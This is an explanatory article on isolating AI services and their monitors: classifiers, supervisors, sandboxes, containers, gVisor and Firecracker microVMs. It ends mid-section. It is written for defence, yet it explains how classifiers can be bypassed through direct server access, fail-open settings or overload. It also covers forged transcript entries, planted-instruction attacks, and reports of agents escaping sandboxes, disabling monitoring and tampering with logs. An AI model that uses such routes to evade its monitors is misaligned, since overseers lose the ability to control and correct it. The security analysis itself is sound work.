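# Running AI systems and their monitors across servers, virtual machines and edge devices: isolation and security boundaries

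## The parts of an AI service, the machines they run on, and what a security boundary is

An AI service such as a chatbot or a coding assistant consists of several programs running on one or more computers. One program computes the model's outputs. Others carry out the actions those outputs specify, screen the model's text, keep records and, if necessary, shut the model down. An operator can put all of these programs on a single machine, spread them over several, or run them on virtual machines, which are computers that exist only in software. The choice affects cost and speed, and determines which programs can read, alter or switch off others.

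Safety software depends heavily on that choice, because a program that watches an AI model is of little use if the model can disable it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites incident reviews in which AI agents broke out of the environments meant to hold them, and follow-up audits which found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

### A coding assistant with five functions

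Take a company that runs a coding assistant for its developers. The assistant has five functions.

- An inference server loads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and computes its outputs.
- A classifier, usually a smaller model, screens the developer's requests and the model's outputs for signs of misuse or unsafe behaviour.
- A sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach, holds the tools: a command line, a file editor, a test runner.
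- A supervisor decides whether to grant requests for files, network connections and credentials, and enforces the decision.
- A log store keeps the record of all this and carries a stop control that ends a session.

A developer asks the assistant to fix a failing test. The classifier passes the request, and the inference server produces text proposing to run the test suite. Nothing has run yet because, as AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* points out, a language model only proposes a tool call, and ordinary application code performs it. The agent is the model together with the code that acts on its proposals; here, that code runs in the sandbox with the tools. The sandbox starts the tests, which need a package from the internet. The supervisor compares the address with its list, opens the connection and adds the company's password to the outgoing request, so the code in the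 sandbox never holds the password. The log store records the request and the decision.

Three of the five functions are for safety. The classifier is a monitor, meaning software that observes a model or agent to detect unsafe behaviour. The supervisor prevents actions, and the log store preserves evidence and gives people a way to intervene. Developers need the sandbox to get work done, but it also limits the damage. The other functions guard against the inference server, but its placement matters too, because whoever controls it can copy the weights or answer requests without sending them through the classifier.

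A list of what each part does is not enough to tell which parts can tamper with others. NVIDIA's agent runtime OpenShell has a supervisor much like the one above, but descriptions of where it runs differ. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* places it inside every sandbox workload, while an NVIDIA product page says it enforces policy outside the agent workload. Abdollahi and colleagues describe the supervisor and the agent as running in separate environments, for instance two containers. These descriptions may refer to different versions or use "workload" in different senses, but the arrangements they describe would be quite different for security.

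### The machines, and three things to do with them

A host is a physical machine, with its operating system, on which other software runs. The kernel is the core of that operating system. It controls memory, disks and network cards, and other programs must request access to them through it. A process is a running program. It has private memory but normally inherits the user identity and open files of the process that started it, so AI Engineer warns against treating private memory as a limit on what a process is allowed to do. A container is a group of processes that have a restricted view of the system but still use the host's kernel.

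A virtual machine has virtual hardware and its own complete operating system, called the guest, which includes a kernel. The hypervisor is the software that divides a physical machine into virtual machines. According to the *hypervisor* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, it manages the guests and controls the flow of instructions between them and the physical hardware.

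A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor with many arithmetic units working in parallel, usually with its own memory. Large models typically run on one or more GPUs. A DPU (data processing unit) is a network card with its own processors and operating system, separate from the host's. An edge device is a phone, computer, vehicle, robot or local gateway that runs software outside a data centre, often in its user's possession.

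An operator can split, merge or virtualise the five functions. Splitting puts them on different machines, so a call inside one computer becomes a message over a network. Merging puts them on one machine, which saves hardware and removes the network between them. Virtualising inserts a hypervisor between the functions and the hardware. *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Hoffman, 2011) lists operational efficiency and the ability to run applications for several operating systems on one computer among the reasons to virtualise.

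The operations can be combined, which causes some confusion. A supervisor and a sandbox in two virtual machines on one server are split across separate kernels but merged onto the same hardware. Whether they count as "separate" depends on who the separation is meant to stop.

### Boundaries and what depends on them

Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* defines a security boundary as a logical separation between domains of code and data with different levels of trust. The post *Why do we call them trust boundaries, anyway?* on the Shostack + Friends Blog reports that Mark Russinovich of Microsoft defines it more strictly, as a wall that code and data cannot cross unless a security policy authorises it. He treats a security boundary as a special kind of trust boundary. A trust boundary is any place where assumptions about identity or permission change, and it can appear on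 a diagram even if nothing enforces it.

Microsoft treats a separation as a security boundary only if it is on the company's list, and it intends to issue a security update or guidance when someone finds a sufficiently severe way through a listed boundary. The list includes the separation between ordinary programs and the kernel, between processes, and between virtual machines. It excludes the separation between administrators and the kernel, since administrators can turn security features off. It also excludes standard Windows Server containers, which share a kernel. Microsoft directs customers with mutually hostile tenants to containers that run under its hypervisor.

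A security boundary depends on its trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security rule to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry also includes firmware. NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the attack surface as the set of points where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or extract data from it. The compromise domain is everything an attacker controls after compromising a given component.

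In the example, the supervisor's attack surface includes the channel through which the sandbox sends requests. Its trusted computing base includes its own code, the kernel it runs on and the processor under that kernel. Its compromise domain depends on what else runs on the same machine.

### The same five functions on one machine and on three

Suppose all five functions run as processes on one server, under separate user accounts. An adversary who takes over the test runner gets the sandbox and whatever the test runner's account can access, while the kernel protects the rest. If the adversary then takes over the kernel, they control the whole server.

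Now suppose the company uses three servers. The inference server and the classifier run on the one with the GPUs, the sandbox runs alone on the second, and the supervisor and log store run on the third.

| The adversary takes over the kernel under... | Compromise domain on one machine | Compromise domain on three machines |
|---|---|---|
| the sandbox | all five functions | the sandbox |
| the inference server | all five functions | the inference server and the classifier |
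| the supervisor | all five functions | the supervisor, the log store and the stop control |

The right-hand column is better in every row but still has two weaknesses. An adversary who takes over the machine running the model also gets the classifier that screens it, because both need the GPUs and so share that machine. And an adversary on the third machine can approve any request from the sandbox and then delete the record, even without controlling the sandbox.

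The column also assumes that the machines do not automatically trust each other. If the sandbox's server stores an administrator's key to the supervisor's server, the three machines form a single compromise domain. James Anderson's report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), described this problem in military networks. Computers accepted messages from other computers on the questionable assumption that the sender was secure, so a hostile user who controlled one machine might compromise the whole network.

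Three virtual machines on one server give the right-hand column for as long as the hypervisor holds, and the left-hand column if it fails.

Many coding agents start from a worse position than the single server described here. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism, and finds that by default the model's output runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent. Any monitor running under that account is inside the compromise domain before an attack begins.

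### The reference monitor

Anderson's panel studied how to secure a computer shared by people with different security clearances. The usual defence at the time, a barrier around the whole system, gave no protection against what the panel called the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who could write and run arbitrary programs. The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses.

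The list can be drawn as a table with a row for each active party and a column for each thing it might use. In the coding assistant, the sandbox's row would have "read, write" under the project folder, "connect" under the package site, and an empty cell under the supervisor's policy file.

Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

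Without the first requirement, an adversary can change the list, and the mechanism will approve whatever the new list permits. Without the second, programs can bypass the mechanism. Anderson holds that any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security machinery and must itself be tamperproof and verifiable. The third requirement matters because a large mechanism might be correct, but nobody could know it. In Anderson's view, hiring people to attack it does not help much, because if they fail, the state of the system is still unknown.

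His worked example was a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, with the operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, as a reference monitor would, but this check was not always invoked. A program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the check suspended. The operating system itself did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams had also already broken into the system, so it was not protected from tampering.

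Li and colleagues applied the same three criteria to current agents. Safety rules written into a model's prompt meet none of them. In experiments on three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, they found that access checks were inside individual tools, so a file write refused by one tool succeeded through another. The agents therefore fail the second criterion, in much the same way as the HIS 635 did. They also fail the first, because each agent writes its own transcript, and all three accepted a forged entry as a genuine user message when they resumed a session. The experiments tested whether a boundary exists in particular versions of the products, not how often a real attack would succeed.

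Although both are called monitors, a reference monitor and the classifier do different jobs. The supervisor is the one that should meet Anderson's requirements. A neural-network classifier can hardly meet the third, since nobody knows how to test one completely. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on such a classifier to enforce the boundary. Its reference monitor sits outside the agent's virtual machine and decides most requests by fixed policy. The monitor passes only the unclear ones to a judge, by default a language model, which is not part of the trusted computing base. If the judge makes a mistake, it can release a request sent to it, but it cannot open a path around the monitor.

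### Four adversaries

An outside attacker has no account on the machines but can send requests to the service or plant text where the agent will read it. Hempel and colleagues consider an attacker who plants text by controlling a web page, an incoming message or a file in a code repository, and who knows the defence in detail.

Another tenant is a customer whose programs run on the same hardware, as is common in cloud computing. Such a tenant is the closest modern equivalent of Anderson's malicious user.

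The host's operator runs the machine, its operating system and its hypervisor. The term covers a cloud provider, any dishonest employee of the provider, and anyone who has broken into its systems.

The fourth adversary is the model or agent itself. Abdollahi and colleagues assume an agent that can escape its sandbox and run any code in its virtual machine, including in the kernel. They make the same assumption whether the agent misbehaves because of planted text, a compromised tool or the model's own behaviour.

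A boundary that stops one kind of attacker may not stop another. Microsoft commits to defending the boundary between one virtual machine and its neighbours. It also offers Shielded Virtual Machines, which are meant to help protect a virtual machine from the host's administrators, but by default it does not fix flaws in that protection with security updates. A company renting a Windows virtual machine therefore has a supported boundary against other tenants, but this feature gives it only best-effort protection against the operator.

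The most important pair for AI monitoring is the operator and the agent, and Abdollahi and colleagues compare three arrangements for it. In the first, software on the host separates the agent from its supervisor. This can protect the supervisor from the agent if the software has no flaw the agent can exploit, but it does not protect it from the operator, who controls that software and can read or change the supervisor.

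The second arrangement runs the agent and supervisor together in one confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory and processor state the hardware hides from the host. The operator can no longer read either of them, but an agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel also gains control of the supervisor. Compared with the first arrangement, the second therefore adds protection from the operator but may weaken protection from the agent.

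The third design, their own, gives the agent and the supervisor separate confidential VMs and routes the agent's file and network traffic through the supervisor's VM. It is meant to withstand both adversaries, even if they cooperate, as long as the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's VM stay sound. The operator can still delay the system or deny it resources. No commercial processor had the necessary Arm features when they wrote, so they tested the design on an emulator and a development board, and their argument still assumes that the hardware's protection works.

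None of the three arrangements deals with planted text on its own. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent following a setup guide from the web that includes an instruction to install a script that will run each time the developer saves a version of the code. Installing such a script is a normal part of setting up a project, the agent has permission to do it, and no security boundary has failed. Their system holds the change back, lets the agent carry on with a provisional copy, and discards the script when it tries to send out a private key. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted-instruction attacks, the system cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that no effect gets out without passing their monitor, whatever the agent does, but they don't guarantee that the monitor will always release the right effects.

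## Splitting a service across several servers

For a large model, the coding assistant's inference server is often a small network rather than the single machine described so far. It has a router in front, one group of machines that reads prompts and another that writes answers. Operators split the server because the model does not fit on one machine or would run too slowly there. With each split, data that used to stay inside one computer crosses a network, where it needs protection.

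### The path of one request

When a developer asks the assistant to fix the failing test, the code around the model sends the service a prompt of perhaps 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Two open-source systems illustrate the prompt's route. vLLM is an inference server, and llm-d runs many inference servers as one service.

The prompt first reaches a router, which llm-d builds from two programs. A proxy ends the encrypted connection from the client and forwards traffic, and an endpoint picker chooses the server for each request. The proxy holds the request while the picker compares the servers' load and stored results. In Red Hat's (2026) trace of a request through such a cluster on Amazon's cloud, the picker has an identity that can read the list of servers but cannot create, change or delete anything. An adversary who took over the picker could misdirect requests but could not use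 that identity to reconfigure the cluster.

The proxy receives the request in plain text before any model does, so it is a convenient place to attach the input classifier. Google Cloud's classifier, Model Armor, checks the prompt against the operator's policies at this point and returns an error if the prompt breaks them. NVIDIA's *Deploy NeMo Guardrails on GKE with Inference Gateway Integration* describes how to attach NVIDIA's own screening software in the same way.

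Next the model reads the whole prompt at once, a phase that engineers call prefill. In every layer it computes key and value vectors for each token, which it will need when it writes later tokens. The stored vectors are the key-value cache, or KV cache. In the second phase, decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time and consults the cache at every step. vLLM's *NixlConnector Usage Guide* puts the two phases on separate servers:

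1. The proxy sends the prompt to a prefill server, which computes the cache and keeps it in memory.
2. The prefill server returns a short message with its address and the numbers of the memory blocks that hold the cache.
3. The proxy sends the request and that message to a decode server.
4. The decode server reads the blocks straight out of the prefill server's memory and generates the answer.
5. The answer streams back through the proxy.

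The prefill server holds the blocks for 30 seconds by default, and longer if the decode server signals that the request is still waiting. In AWS Neuron's *Disaggregated Inference*, a design for Amazon's AI chips, the prefill server produces one token but discards it, so every token the user sees comes from the decode server.

An output classifier can check the answer on its way back. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the completion through a group of classification models before the completion reaches the developer or, if it proposes a tool call, the code that executes the call.

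### What crosses the network

Operators also divide the model itself. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer and computes partial results. According to *Tensor Parallelism and Pipeline Parallelism for LLM Inference*, the GPUs add these results together twice per layer. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a group of consecutive layers and passes its results to the machine with the next group.

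The amounts of data differ widely. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and passes 4,096 two-byte numbers (8 KB) per token from one layer to the next. It also stores eight key vectors and eight value vectors per token in each layer, each with 128 numbers. These vectors take up 4 KB per token in each layer, 128 KB per token across all layers and 256 MB for a prompt of 2,048 tokens, which matches the figure in *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026). The model is small enough to fit on one GPU, but it shows the relative sizes.

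| Split | What crosses | For a 2,048-token prompt | For each new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | partial results to be added | 64 exchanges of 16 MB | 64 exchanges of 8 KB |
| Pipeline parallelism, two machines | the output of the first machine's last layer | 16 MB | 8 KB |
| Prefill and decode on separate servers | the KV cache | 256 MB | nothing |

Tensor parallelism works best among GPUs in the same machine, where links are fastest. vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* gives the example of 16 GPUs in two machines, with tensor parallelism across the eight GPUs in each and pipeline parallelism between the machines.

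Services separate prefill from decode because the two strain different parts of the hardware. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) describes prefill as limited by arithmetic and decode by memory bandwidth. When they share a GPU, one user's long prompt can also interrupt other users' answers. vLLM's *Disaggregated Prefilling (experimental)* recommends the separation for controlling such delays, but warns that it does not increase throughput. vLLM still labels its version experimental, although *Not All Prefills Are Equal* calls the technique the industry standard and names DeepSeek and Google's Gemini among its users.

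Transferring the cache can delay the answer. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) compares two ways of doing it. Mooncake, another serving system, sends the cache layer by layer while prefill is still running, so the transfer adds little or no delay. vLLM's connector fetches the cache after prefill, so the user waits for the entire transfer before seeing the first word. Any protection that slows the link will also delay the first word, which gives operators a reason to leave the link unprotected.

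### Trust between the machines

When two parts of a model share a machine, the machine's kernel and hardware control access to the data passing between them. When the parts run on separate machines, the receiver has to verify who sent each message, and the link has to keep others from reading or changing it. The receiver also needs a decoder, which is code that turns incoming bytes back into numbers and instructions. If an adversary can send bytes to the decoder, it has to safely handle even those designed to attack it.

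vLLM leaves most of this to the operator. vLLM's *Security* calls all communication between machines "insecure by default", including KV cache transfers and the traffic of tensor and pipeline parallelism, and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. Part of the reason lies in PyTorch, the software library that carries some of this traffic. PyTorch's distributed features send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere and, for the sake of speed, include no authorisation. Even an installation on one machine can be exposed, because PyTorch may by default listen on every network interface the machine has.

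An isolated network keeps outsiders out but does not encrypt its traffic, so an adversary who gets onto it can read everyone's prompts. The vLLM project suggests adding encryption from outside, either with IPsec, which encrypts traffic at the network level, or with mutual TLS, in which both ends prove their identity with certificates. Red Hat's cluster uses mutual TLS between its programs. Mutual TLS usually works through a small proxy next to each program, but fast cache transfers typically use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between memories without involving the processors. The proxy cannot encrypt traffic that doesn't pass through it, so an operator who has turned on mutual TLS should check whether it covers the cache transfers.

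Direct memory access also limits what the receiving machine can check. In *fabric-lib* (2025), a system tested in production, the decode server reserves memory and tells the prefill server where to write. Once it has counted the expected number of transfers, it starts generating from whatever the cache contains. A prefill server controlled by an adversary could therefore supply a cache that does not match the prompt the classifier approved. The decode server can also influence the prefill server, because vLLM now has an optional mode in which, from the second turn of a conversation, the prefill server reads stored blocks back from the decode server. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* describes the transfer as strictly one-way.

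The decoders have been a serious weakness. Some data formats can contain instructions that run during decoding, not just values. *Parallelism and Scaling* warns that vLLM's machines exchange data in a format that lets an adversary with network access run arbitrary code. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Oligo Security had traced critical flaws in inference servers from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and several open-source projects to the same unsafe decoding code, which had spread as projects copied it from one another. An operator who ran two different products to avoid a shared flaw may therefore have had the same flaw in both.

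According to OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, the vLLM maintainers did not fix a remote code execution flaw in multi-node clusters because the fix was invasive and the affected engine had been off by default for some time. They advised anyone still using that engine across several machines to keep it on a secure network. The newer engine does not have the flaw.

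A model split across several machines may still be a single compromise domain. vLLM can use Ray, a framework for running programs on many computers. Anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on every machine in it, so vLLM treats the whole cluster as one trust domain. Operators should assume that an adversary who takes over one worker controls every machine in the cluster. When vLLM starts Ray workers on other machines, it may also copy the main process's environment variables to them, including any passwords and access tokens, unless the operator has listed those variables as exceptions.

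### Going around the classifier

When a router sends every prompt through a classifier, the inference servers behind it still accept requests over the network and have no way to check whether a request came through the router. Anyone who can reach a server directly can therefore get answers without any screening, however good the classifier is.

vLLM can require an API key, but the key protects only some of the server's endpoints. Callers without a key can still use the same model through other endpoints, some of which let them pause generation or replace the model's weights. The vLLM project therefore advises operators not to rely on the key alone.

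The programs most likely to reach the server are others in the same data centre, including the agent's own sandbox. vLLM comes with an optional demonstration tool that runs model-written code in a container, and the *Security* page warns that this container has no network isolation by default and may be able to reach internal services. An agent running code there could send prompts to its own model, bypassing the classifier and leaving no entry in the router's log. The classifier therefore fails Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked.

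Requests can escape screening even when they pass through the router. In Google Cloud's *Configure an extension to call a Google service*, the operator writes a rule that selects which requests the classifier sees, such as those sent to the chat address. If the model also answers at an address the rule does not cover, requests sent there go unchecked. The number of entrances depends on the design. NVIDIA's *Overall Architecture* describes two designs for its Dynamo serving system. In one, a single front end receives all requests and picks the worker. In the other, a gateway receives them and forwards each to a small front end beside the chosen worker, so every worker has its own entrance to guard.

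Network rules are the usual remedy. The firewall lets the inference servers accept requests only from the router, opens their internal ports only to one another, and blocks the sandbox from reaching any of them. The vLLM project also recommends a proxy that allows only listed API endpoints. This is safer than listing the dangerous endpoints to block, because a new version of the software may add more. These rules restrict which machines can send requests, but they do not show that the classifier ran. Other programs on the router's machine can also send requests, and so can the router while its classifier is switched off.

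Signed requests close that gap. After approving a prompt, the classifier digitally signs the text together with an expiry time and a number it never reuses. The inference server checks the signature before starting work and refuses any request without a valid one. Only the classifier holds the signing key. The servers hold a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. An adversary who copies a signature cannot attach it to a different prompt, and the expiry time and unique number stop them from sending the same prompt again. The classifier must sign the prompt in its final form, because any later rewriting by the router would invalidate the signature or, if the servers ignored the change, let unscreened text in.

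A signature on the prompt doesn't ensure that the answer goes through the output classifier. For that, the operator still needs a network rule that lets inference servers send answers only to the router. Neither remedy helps once an adversary controls the inference server, because they can then skip the check.

### Caches that users share

Many prompts begin with the same text. Every request to the coding assistant, for example, starts with the same instructions, often followed by the same project files. A server that keeps the cache from an earlier request can skip processing this shared text again. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* calls the technique "almost a free lunch" and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and most open-source serving software use it.

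vLLM divides a prompt into blocks and labels each full block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tokens in the block and everything before them. If a later prompt produces the same fingerprint, the server reuses the stored block. Take blocks of four tokens and a new prompt whose first ten tokens match an old one. The server reuses the first two blocks, which is eight tokens. The third block matches only halfway, so the server computes it again.

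Users can observe the time saved because the first word of the answer arrives sooner. Someone who guesses how another customer's prompt begins can send the guess and learn from the response time whether it was right. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that an attacker can repeat this to reconstruct parts of a prompt with only ordinary access to the service. vLLM's *Security* page cites research in which a match of only eight tokens gave a score of 0.99 for telling stored prompts from new ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

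How much this matters depends on who shares the cache. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) distinguishes sharing within one user's requests, within an organisation, and across all of a provider's customers. Distributed serving can increase the number of users who share a cache. llm-d's *Architecture* describes a function that lets one server fetch cached blocks from another's memory, so everyone the cluster serves may share them.

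vLLM's countermeasure is a salt, a secret value that the server mixes into the fingerprint of the first block. Since each fingerprint depends on the blocks before it, prompts with different salts never match, even if their text is identical. The project's own pages disagree about the price. *Automatic Prefix Caching* says that salts protect users "without compromising performance", while *Security* says that they make the cache less efficient. The second must be right whenever people with different salts send prompts that start the same way. The loss can be large: according to *CachePrune* (2026), confining reuse to a single user's session drastically lowers the hit rate, takes more memory and cancels much of the speed that caching was meant to provide.

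For the coding assistant, one salt for the whole company would be a reasonable compromise. Most of the text in a developer's prompts also appears in colleagues' prompts, and little of it appears in outsiders' prompts, so the company would lose little speed. Developers could still probe one another's prompts, which may matter if some of them work on confidential projects.

A salt reduces one risk but does not separate customers. The *Security* page says that vLLM provides no isolation between tenants on the same server, because it schedules their requests together and shares other caches between them. For example, callers may label their images with identifiers they choose. If two callers use the same identifier for different images, the second gets an answer based on the first one's image. The project recommends a separate copy of the server for each customer who must be kept apart from the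 others.

### Outages, and classifiers that fail open

A chain of components works only when all of them do. Suppose a request passes through a router, an input classifier, a prefill server, a decode server and an output classifier, each of which works 99.9 per cent of the time and fails independently. The whole chain then works 0.999⁵ of the time, or about 99.5 per cent, which means it is down for 43.7 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours for a single component.

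The two classifiers account for about 17.5 of those hours, during which the model itself is working but requests stop because the classifiers fail closed. An operator under pressure to keep the service running can avoid this downtime by letting the classifiers fail open, so that requests continue unscreened when a classifier does not answer.

Serving software already offers this choice for other components, where less depends on it. In Red Hat's example, the endpoint picker fails open, so if it becomes unreachable, the proxy falls back to ordinary load balancing and the service may become slower. Red Hat recommends failing closed when no request may be served without the picker's decision. A fail-open setting for a classifier looks much the same in a configuration file, but if the classifier becomes unreachable, the service keeps running without screening.

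Operators may also set a classifier to fail open for reasons unrelated to outages. In one version of its instructions for Model Armor, Google Cloud warned that the classifier could not screen streamed answers, which appear word by word as the model writes them. It told operators with both streamed and ordinary traffic to set the classifier to fail open, which let streamed answers through unscreened. Google may have changed this since.

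Replicas make the choice easier. If the operator runs two copies of each classifier and either can do the job, a classifier is unavailable only when both copies are down, which happens 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the time.

| Arrangement | Outage per year | Service with a classifier missing |
|---|---|---|
| One of each classifier, failing closed | 43.7 hours | none |
| One of each classifier, failing open | 26.3 hours | 17.5 hours |
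| Two of each classifier, failing closed | 26.3 hours | none |

With duplicates, failing closed adds only about a minute of outage a year compared with failing open, so there is much less reason to fail open. But the operator has to pay for the second copies, which may be expensive for a classifier that needs GPUs.

The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the two copies fail independently, and they often do not. A faulty update or the loss of a shared network can disable both. If one failure in ten has a common cause that disables both copies of a classifier, the two pairs together cause about 1.8 hours of outage a year instead of a minute. That is still far below 17.5 hours, but the operator now gains more by installing updates on one copy at a time than by buying a third copy.

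The model needs replicas for the same reason. Modular's *Data, tensor, pipeline, expert and hybrid parallelisms* defines a replica as a copy with its own weights that handles requests independently. Tensor and pipeline parallelism reduce availability because losing any one machine stops the model. A model spread over four machines, each available 99.9 per cent of the time, is available about 99.6 per cent of the time. Two such groups, again failing independently, raise availability to 99.998 per cent.

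The calculations above cover only accidental failures. An attacker who can overload a classifier with traffic can choose when it fails, and if it fails open, this turns off screening without the attacker having to break into anything. More replicas make such an attack harder but do not rule it out. An operator can limit the damage by letting classifiers fail open only for requests where an unscreened answer could do little harm, and having them fail closed for requests that can lead to tool calls. The operator can also store any unscreened outputs and run them through the classifier once it recovers, to at least learn which ones it would have blocked.

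## Running programs side by side: processes, containers and virtual machines

The coding assistant's sandbox may share a physical machine with its supervisor, or with another company's sandbox. Software then has to keep them apart. Operators mostly choose among four arrangements: an ordinary process, a container, a container whose kernel is an ordinary program, and a small virtual machine. To compare them, suppose the test runner opens a file it needs in the project folder. Then an adversary takes over the test runner and tries to open the supervisor's policy file on the same machine.

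### An ordinary process

To open the file, the test runner makes a system call, a request to the kernel that includes the file's name. The processor switches to a privileged mode, and the kernel checks whether the program's user account may read the file. If the supervisor has its own account and keeps its policy file private, the kernel refuses the adversary's request. If both programs run under the developer's account, the kernel normally grants it.

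Page tables protect the supervisor's memory from the test runner. Each process has its own set of addresses, and its page tables map each address to a piece of physical memory. The kernel maintains these tables and leaves the supervisor's memory out of the test runner's tables. However, debugging tools can read another process's memory through the kernel, which may allow this if both processes run under the same account.

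All processes on the machine share the kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a flaw in the code behind any of them may let a program run its own instructions in privileged mode. File permissions and page tables then no longer restrain the program, and an adversary who controls it controls the whole host.

Permissions tied to an account are often too broad for an agent. Landlock, a Linux feature, lets a process give up access to all files outside a list of paths, without an administrator's help. The kernel applies the rule to the process and every program it starts, and none of them can lift it. A test runner limited to the project folder and the system's libraries could not open the policy file, even when running under the developer's account. *Sandlock* (2026) confines agents' code with Linux features that need no administrator. The goal is to add less than 10 milliseconds to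 a program's start, because a single piece of that code may run for only 50 milliseconds.

Claude Code also uses the operating system's controls. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code's sandbox allows reading, limits writing to the project's workspace and blocks network access by default. Under these rules, the adversary could read the policy file if the account permits it, but could not change it. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84 per cent. Users had been approving about 93 per cent of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them closely.

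### A container

In a container, the test runner makes the same system call to the same kernel, but the kernel looks up the name in a different list of files. Namespaces give a group of processes their own view of the file system, the network and the other running processes. If the operator has put only the project folder in that view, the adversary's request fails because the view doesn't include the policy file.

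Control groups limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes can use. They stop a runaway test from using up the resources the supervisor needs, but they don't restrict which files the test can open. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that Linux implements both features as extra properties attached to each process. From the host, a process in a container looks like any other.

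The third component is seccomp, a filter that checks each system call before the kernel carries it out. It can block a call entirely or allow it only with certain arguments. It can't filter calls by file name, because the argument it receives is only the memory address where the name is stored. An operator who wants to restrict access to particular files therefore also needs namespaces or Landlock.

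*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes seccomp, which filters the system calls a program can make, as the most important security boundary in a Linux container, but it forces a choice between security and compatibility. The paper reports that a trivial program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224. A coding agent's sandbox has to run compilers, package managers and whatever the project depends on, so its filter must allow closer to 224. The kernel code behind those calls stays within reach, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a kernel bug in one container as a bug in all of them. An adversary who exploits it gains control of the host, the supervisor and every neighbouring container.

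### A container with its own kernel: gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the container and the host. Each sandbox has its own Sentry, which handles the programs' system calls in place of the host kernel. When the test runner opens its project file, the Sentry intercepts the call. The Sentry is not allowed to open files on the host, so it sends the request to a helper process, the Gofer, which opens the file and passes it back. Later reads go from the Sentry to the host kernel. The Gofer serves only the container's own files, so the test runner again cannot reach the policy file.

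*The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that gVisor's Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls while using only 55 system calls to the host. A seccomp filter blocked all other calls to the host, including those that open files and create network connections, which gVisor's engineers had identified as common routes of attack.

A gVisor sandbox therefore shares with its neighbours only the host kernel code that handles those 55 calls and the Gofer's. An adversary who exploits a flaw in the Sentry gains a tightly restricted process on the host. To go further, they need a second flaw, in the code that process can still reach. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) still rates gVisor's isolation below that of a full virtual machine because gVisor depends on the host's operating system. Programs that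 need one of the missing system calls may not run.

### A microVM: Firecracker

A microVM is a virtual machine with very few virtual devices. Amazon built the program Firecracker to create microVMs for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs. Firecracker works with KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that uses the processor's support for virtual machines.

Here the test runner's system call goes to the guest's own kernel, which checks permissions on the guest's own disk. If the guest has already loaded the file into memory, the host does not take part at all. Otherwise the guest has to read a virtual disk, for which Firecracker uses virtio, an open standard for virtual devices:

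1. The guest kernel writes a request into a queue in memory that Firecracker can also read. The request names a position on the disk and a place in memory for the result.
2. The guest sends a notification by writing to an agreed address. The processor pauses the guest and passes control to the host.
3. Firecracker reads the request, fetches the data from the file that serves as the guest's disk, and copies it to the place the guest named.
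4. Firecracker marks the request as finished in the queue and interrupts the guest, which continues.

Firecracker gives the guest a bare disk instead of access to the host's folders. Agache and colleagues explain that file systems are large and complex, so using a bare disk keeps the guest away from much of the host kernel's code. The policy file is not on the guest's disk.

Memory has a similar extra layer. The guest kernel keeps page tables for its own processes, but the "physical" addresses in them are virtual. The hypervisor keeps a second set of tables that translates these into real physical addresses. Suppose the test runner's page 5 maps to the guest's page 20, which maps to the host's page 730. An adversary who controls the guest kernel can map page 5 to any guest page, but only the hypervisor's tables determine which host page that guest page maps to.

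Looking up a memory address can take more reads in a virtual machine. Page tables typically have four levels, so an ordinary lookup takes four memory reads. In a virtual machine, each of the guest's four tables has a guest address, which takes four reads to translate, plus one more to read the table entry. That makes 20 reads, and translating the final address takes another four, for a total of 24. Processors cache recent translations, so they rarely make all 24 reads.

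An adversary who takes over the guest kernel controls only the sandbox. The next barrier is Firecracker, which had about 50,000 lines of code at the time of the paper, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, the program usually used for this job. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, and a wrapper called the jailer confines that process to its own namespaces, 24 system calls and a short list of device commands. A flaw in Firecracker therefore exposes a process more tightly restricted than most containers. The microVMs all share KVM, which has about 120,000 lines, and a flaw there exposes the host kernel directly.

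### The conditions for virtualisation

Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg stated in 1974 what a hypervisor has to achieve.

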